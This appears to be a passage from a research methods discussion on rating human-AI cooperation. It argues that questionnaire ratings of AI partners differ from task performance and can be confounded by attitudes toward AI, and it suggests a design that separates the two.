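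These scales measure how cooperation feels, which can differ from how well a team performs. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, people rated the public facilitator higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, although groups were equally accurate with either. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, groups shared more facts with GPT-4o, but people rated their groups about the same with or without it. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may refuse to use an AI they dislike, even if it improves their results. But ratings shouldn't be combined with task results in a c score, because people who are generally positive about AI would give higher ratings on several scales, creating a correlation unrelated to performance.

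Comparing ratings of human and AI partners also requires measurement invariance. People may judge the same behaviour differently when they know it came from a machine. After playing the card game, participants learned whether their partner had been human and then filled in the questionnaire. Their ratings could therefore reflect both how the partner played and what they think of AI. Telling only half of the participants before they answer would separate the two effects.
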